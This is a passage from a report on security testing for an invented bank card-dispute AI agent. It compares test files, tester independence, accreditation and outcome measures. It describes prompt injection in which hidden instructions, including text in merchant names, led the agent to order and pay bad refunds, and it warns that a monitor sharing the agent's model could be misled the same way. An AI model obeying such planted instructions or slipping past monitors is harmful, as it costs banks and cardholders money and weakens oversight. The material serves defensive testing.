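Anyone who stole this file would have four wordings that work against the agent, so the bank should store the raw results separately from the summary and, if possible, let a supervisor inspect them at the bank. The file for the low-rated research summariser might need only one or two pages.

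### Two files on the card-dispute agent

Both of these invented files have something under every heading.

| Item | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Model version 4; lists the policy folder and every permission | "Hosted language model, latest version" |
| Threat model | Updated 5 August, after the team found the policy folder | Approved in January |
| Test plan | Dated 7 August; any refund without a matching duplicate charge is a failure | "Supplier's standard injection test" |
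| Raw results | 3,000 attempts on version 4; 30 bad orders, 2 of them paid; full logs | Supplier's certificate: 300 attempts, no successes |
| Severity | Double refund rated high because any cardholder could repeat it | "No significant findings" |
| Repairs | Double refund fixed in 5 days; approval screen changed in 41 days, 11 days late | "All actions closed" |
| Retests | No double refund in 20 attempts; staff approved 2 of 20 false claims, down from 8 of 10 | "Not required" |
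| Accepted risks | Model still obeys some hidden text; M. Koh, head of card operations, accepts losses of up to S$1,000 a month until the model changes | "Residual risk low", accepted by the AI committee |
| Monitoring | Monthly reports, including planted attacks that staff missed | Dashboard with every indicator green |
| Board | Paper on the late repair; minutes show that the board set a new deadline | One slide: "AI security testing complete" |

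The certificate in file B is genuine, but the supplier made its 300 attempts on version 3, without a refund tool. The January threat model also predates version 4 and omits the policy folder. Since the inventory entry gives no version number, a reader could read the whole file without noticing that its parts describe different systems.

A reviewer can expose this quickly by following one threat through the file. In file A, the threat of a hidden instruction leads to a test case, 30 bad orders, a severity rating and an accepted risk with an owner. In file B, it leads only to the certificate. The reviewer should also work backwards from the live system, for example by picking a refund order that the payment system rejected last month and asking who looked at the alert. Staff can write a tidy file the week before an inspection, but making it match the payment system's logs would be much harder.

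File A contains more bad news, and a supervisor might well criticise the late repair. The retest of the approval screen is also small. It found two approvals in 20 claims, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. But the bank knows about these weaknesses, and somebody is responsible for each.

The board's paper needs as much care as the test report. Directors who read only that the agent paid two bad refunds in 3,000 attempts would probably think the problem negligible, although the flaw worked every time once somebody knew about it. Average scores can also mislead them. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board from a company with a commercial interest in AI assurance, argues that strength in some controls can't make up for certain failures in others, such as an untested emergency stop or unrestricted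 access to customers' money. This is sensible, because an attacker needs only one control to fail. On that view, a bank that scored full marks on nine controls but had never tried switching off the refund tool should tell its board about the tool first.

### Who may test, and who must be independent of whom

DORA requires financial firms to use independent testers, who may work for the firm. If they do, the firm must avoid conflicts of interest when designing and conducting the test. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, advises firms in non-binding guidance to fully include AI systems in this testing, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*.

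The bank in Singapore could divide the work on the dispute agent like this:

| Who | Work | Independent of |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Replay saved attacks after each change | No one, so they can't close a finding themselves |
| Security staff | Devise new attacks; retest repairs | Developers and the agent's owner |
| Outside testers | Full test before a new model version | The bank's developers and the suppliers of the model and filters |
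| Model validators | Check the test design, success rates and risk rating | Developers, owner and testers |
| Internal audit | Trace samples through the file; check that the others did their work | Everyone above |

Validators and security testers need each other because they tend to miss different things. A validator trained in statistics would notice that 300 attempts used only 30 wordings, but might not think of inserting instructions into the merchant name. A security tester might think of that attack at once, then report a success rate from far too few attempts.

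MAS found that most of the banks it reviewed required independent validation only for AI with higher risk ratings. For the rest, they used peer review, usually by another team of developers in the same unit. One bank required independent validation of all its AI and varied the depth by risk rating. Peer review takes few resources and catches honest mistakes, but it is a weak check on an agent that pays out money, because the reviewer may report to the same manager who promised the launch date.

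Outside testers can lose their independence too. If the head of card operations hires them, they may soften their findings in the hope of another contract. The risk department could hire them instead and receive the first draft of their report at the same time as the agent's owner. If the institution keeps that draft on file, a reviewer can see whether a finding's severity dropped from high to medium in the final version, and ask why.

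A monitoring system can raise a similar problem because, as Certavixx Technologies warns, it may share models or data with the system it evaluates. If the bank used the dispute agent's model to review the agent's sessions, a hidden instruction that misled the agent might also mislead the monitoring system.

Small firms can't staff five separate groups. *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that smaller banks in Hong Kong could struggle with model governance under the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's latest paper. An insurance broker with four IT staff could buy the test from an outside firm and ask its compliance officer to trace two or three findings through the file. This would still keep the most important separation, because the person who built or owns the system wouldn't decide whether it passed.

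### Choosing qualified testers

Singapore has begun to accredit firms that test AI. The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of the media and telecoms regulator IMDA, launched its AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 14 October 2026. The programme began with five firms, which AsiaOne named as PwC Singapore, Resaro, Vulcan, Knovel Engineering and AIDX Tech. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of testing in which a firm has shown competence.

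According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks a testing firm's technical work against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing language-model applications, and looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity. The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications, so accreditation is little help to a bank choosing testers for a conventional fraud-scoring model.

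The foundation acknowledges that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that the buyer remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk. An assessment applies to the system as it was on the day, and doesn't cover later changes, differences in deployment, or risks from connections to other companies' systems. These are large gaps for the dispute agent. The most serious flaw in the invented test was in the payment system, which refunded the same charge twice, and a firm that tested only the language-model application could have missed it. The foundation's description of the programme doesn't mention penetration testing, so the bank should check separately that the firm can do it.

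Before hiring a firm, the bank should ask which competencies the firm's accreditation covers, when the accreditation expires and which people will do the work. It could also ask for a redacted report from the firm's test of another agent that controls tools. If the report lists only offensive replies and wrong answers, the firm may have little experience of attacks that move money.

Experienced testers are scarce. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the foundation's earlier testing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors since February 2025. In the United Kingdom, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that AI assurance work was fragmented and largely ad hoc. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the national accreditation body, UKAS, had not accredited any existing AI assurance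 certifications when the British government published its plan for the industry in September 2025. UKAS has been developing accreditation for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, but that certification is not evidence that the holder can break into an agent.

### What supervisors have found

MAS examined selected banks in mid-2024 and published its information paper that December. MAS was collecting good practices for others to copy, so the paper can't show how common bad practice was. Most of the banks had a formal inventory and a process for tracking problems from discovery to resolution. All of them monitored their AI after launch, and a few had kill switches for their most critical systems.

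The paper contains little on security testing. It lists "model vulnerability testing to assess cyber security risks" among the tests that banks had adopted for generative AI, but gives no attack success rates or examples of findings. MAS left cyber controls to its other publications. The banks were also using generative AI cautiously in 2024, mostly to help staff, with a person checking the output before it reached customers. An agent that refunds S$500 without approval goes well beyond what most of them were doing, so their practices then are a minimum for such a system.

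The UK's later CBEST review dealt mainly with ordinary security weaknesses, and neither it nor the MAS paper reports a penalty for failing to test an AI system against attack. A supervisor may still have imposed one, because both documents describe practices across unnamed firms and supervisors usually keep inspection letters confidential. A compliance officer looking for a precedent should search the enforcement notices of each regulator that supervises the firm. A bank shouldn't tell its board that fines for poor AI testing are common, or that the lack of a well-known case makes testing optional.

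### Paperwork and results

A bank can keep all the records and still be insecure, which is a more damaging criticism of such files than the work they take. The Financial Stability Board's 2026 consultation sets out 12 sound practices, the last two covering cyber, IT and third-party risks, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. Certavixx Technologies objects that the practices describe controls without explaining how a board or supervisor could verify that the controls worked. It also points out that every case study in the consultation is a success story and none shows a control under stress.

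Its remedy is a time-stamped record showing that each control operated when the bank needed it, and a new review whenever the system changes. This would catch file B, whose certificate belongs to an older model. But it would also produce more records, and even a perfect log doesn't show that a control is effective. For example, the dispute agent's filter might log every receipt it screened while letting through all the hidden instructions.

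Supervisors can avoid much of this problem by measuring results, such as how long the bank takes to stop an attack, because results are harder to produce on paper. Suppose the bank plants a forbidden refund order every quarter, without warning staff, and records how long they take to switch off the refund tool. In the first year the times are 31, 12, 9 and 6 hours, and in the second they are 5, 4, 3 and 2. If nothing had changed, the chance of the four shortest times all falling in the second year would be 1 in 70. Eight timings are therefore enough to show an improvement this large, although staff may have learned to expect the drills.

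The bank and the supervisor have to agree on when the measurement starts and stops. In the simulated attack, the bank took 78 hours to switch off the tool, but it would have looked excellent if it had reported only its "time to detect". Measuring from the first bad refund until no more can go out makes such a delay harder to overlook.

Repeat findings are another useful measure. If testers report 12 flaws this year and five have the same cause as a flaw that the bank recorded as repaired last year, its repairs aren't lasting. Repeats should be counted by cause, because nearly every prompt injection has new wording and would otherwise count as a new flaw. A low total is much less reassuring than a low number of repeats, since a bank can achieve it by hiring weaker testers or giving them fewer days. Supervisors should also ask for the number of tester-days and attempted attacks.

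Actual losses are a poor measure on their own. A year without false refunds may mean that the controls worked or that no gang tried, and the bank can't tell which without planting attacks. Good results could justify shorter written reports, especially for low-rated tools. The bank would still need its raw logs, because a supervisor couldn't check the timings without them.
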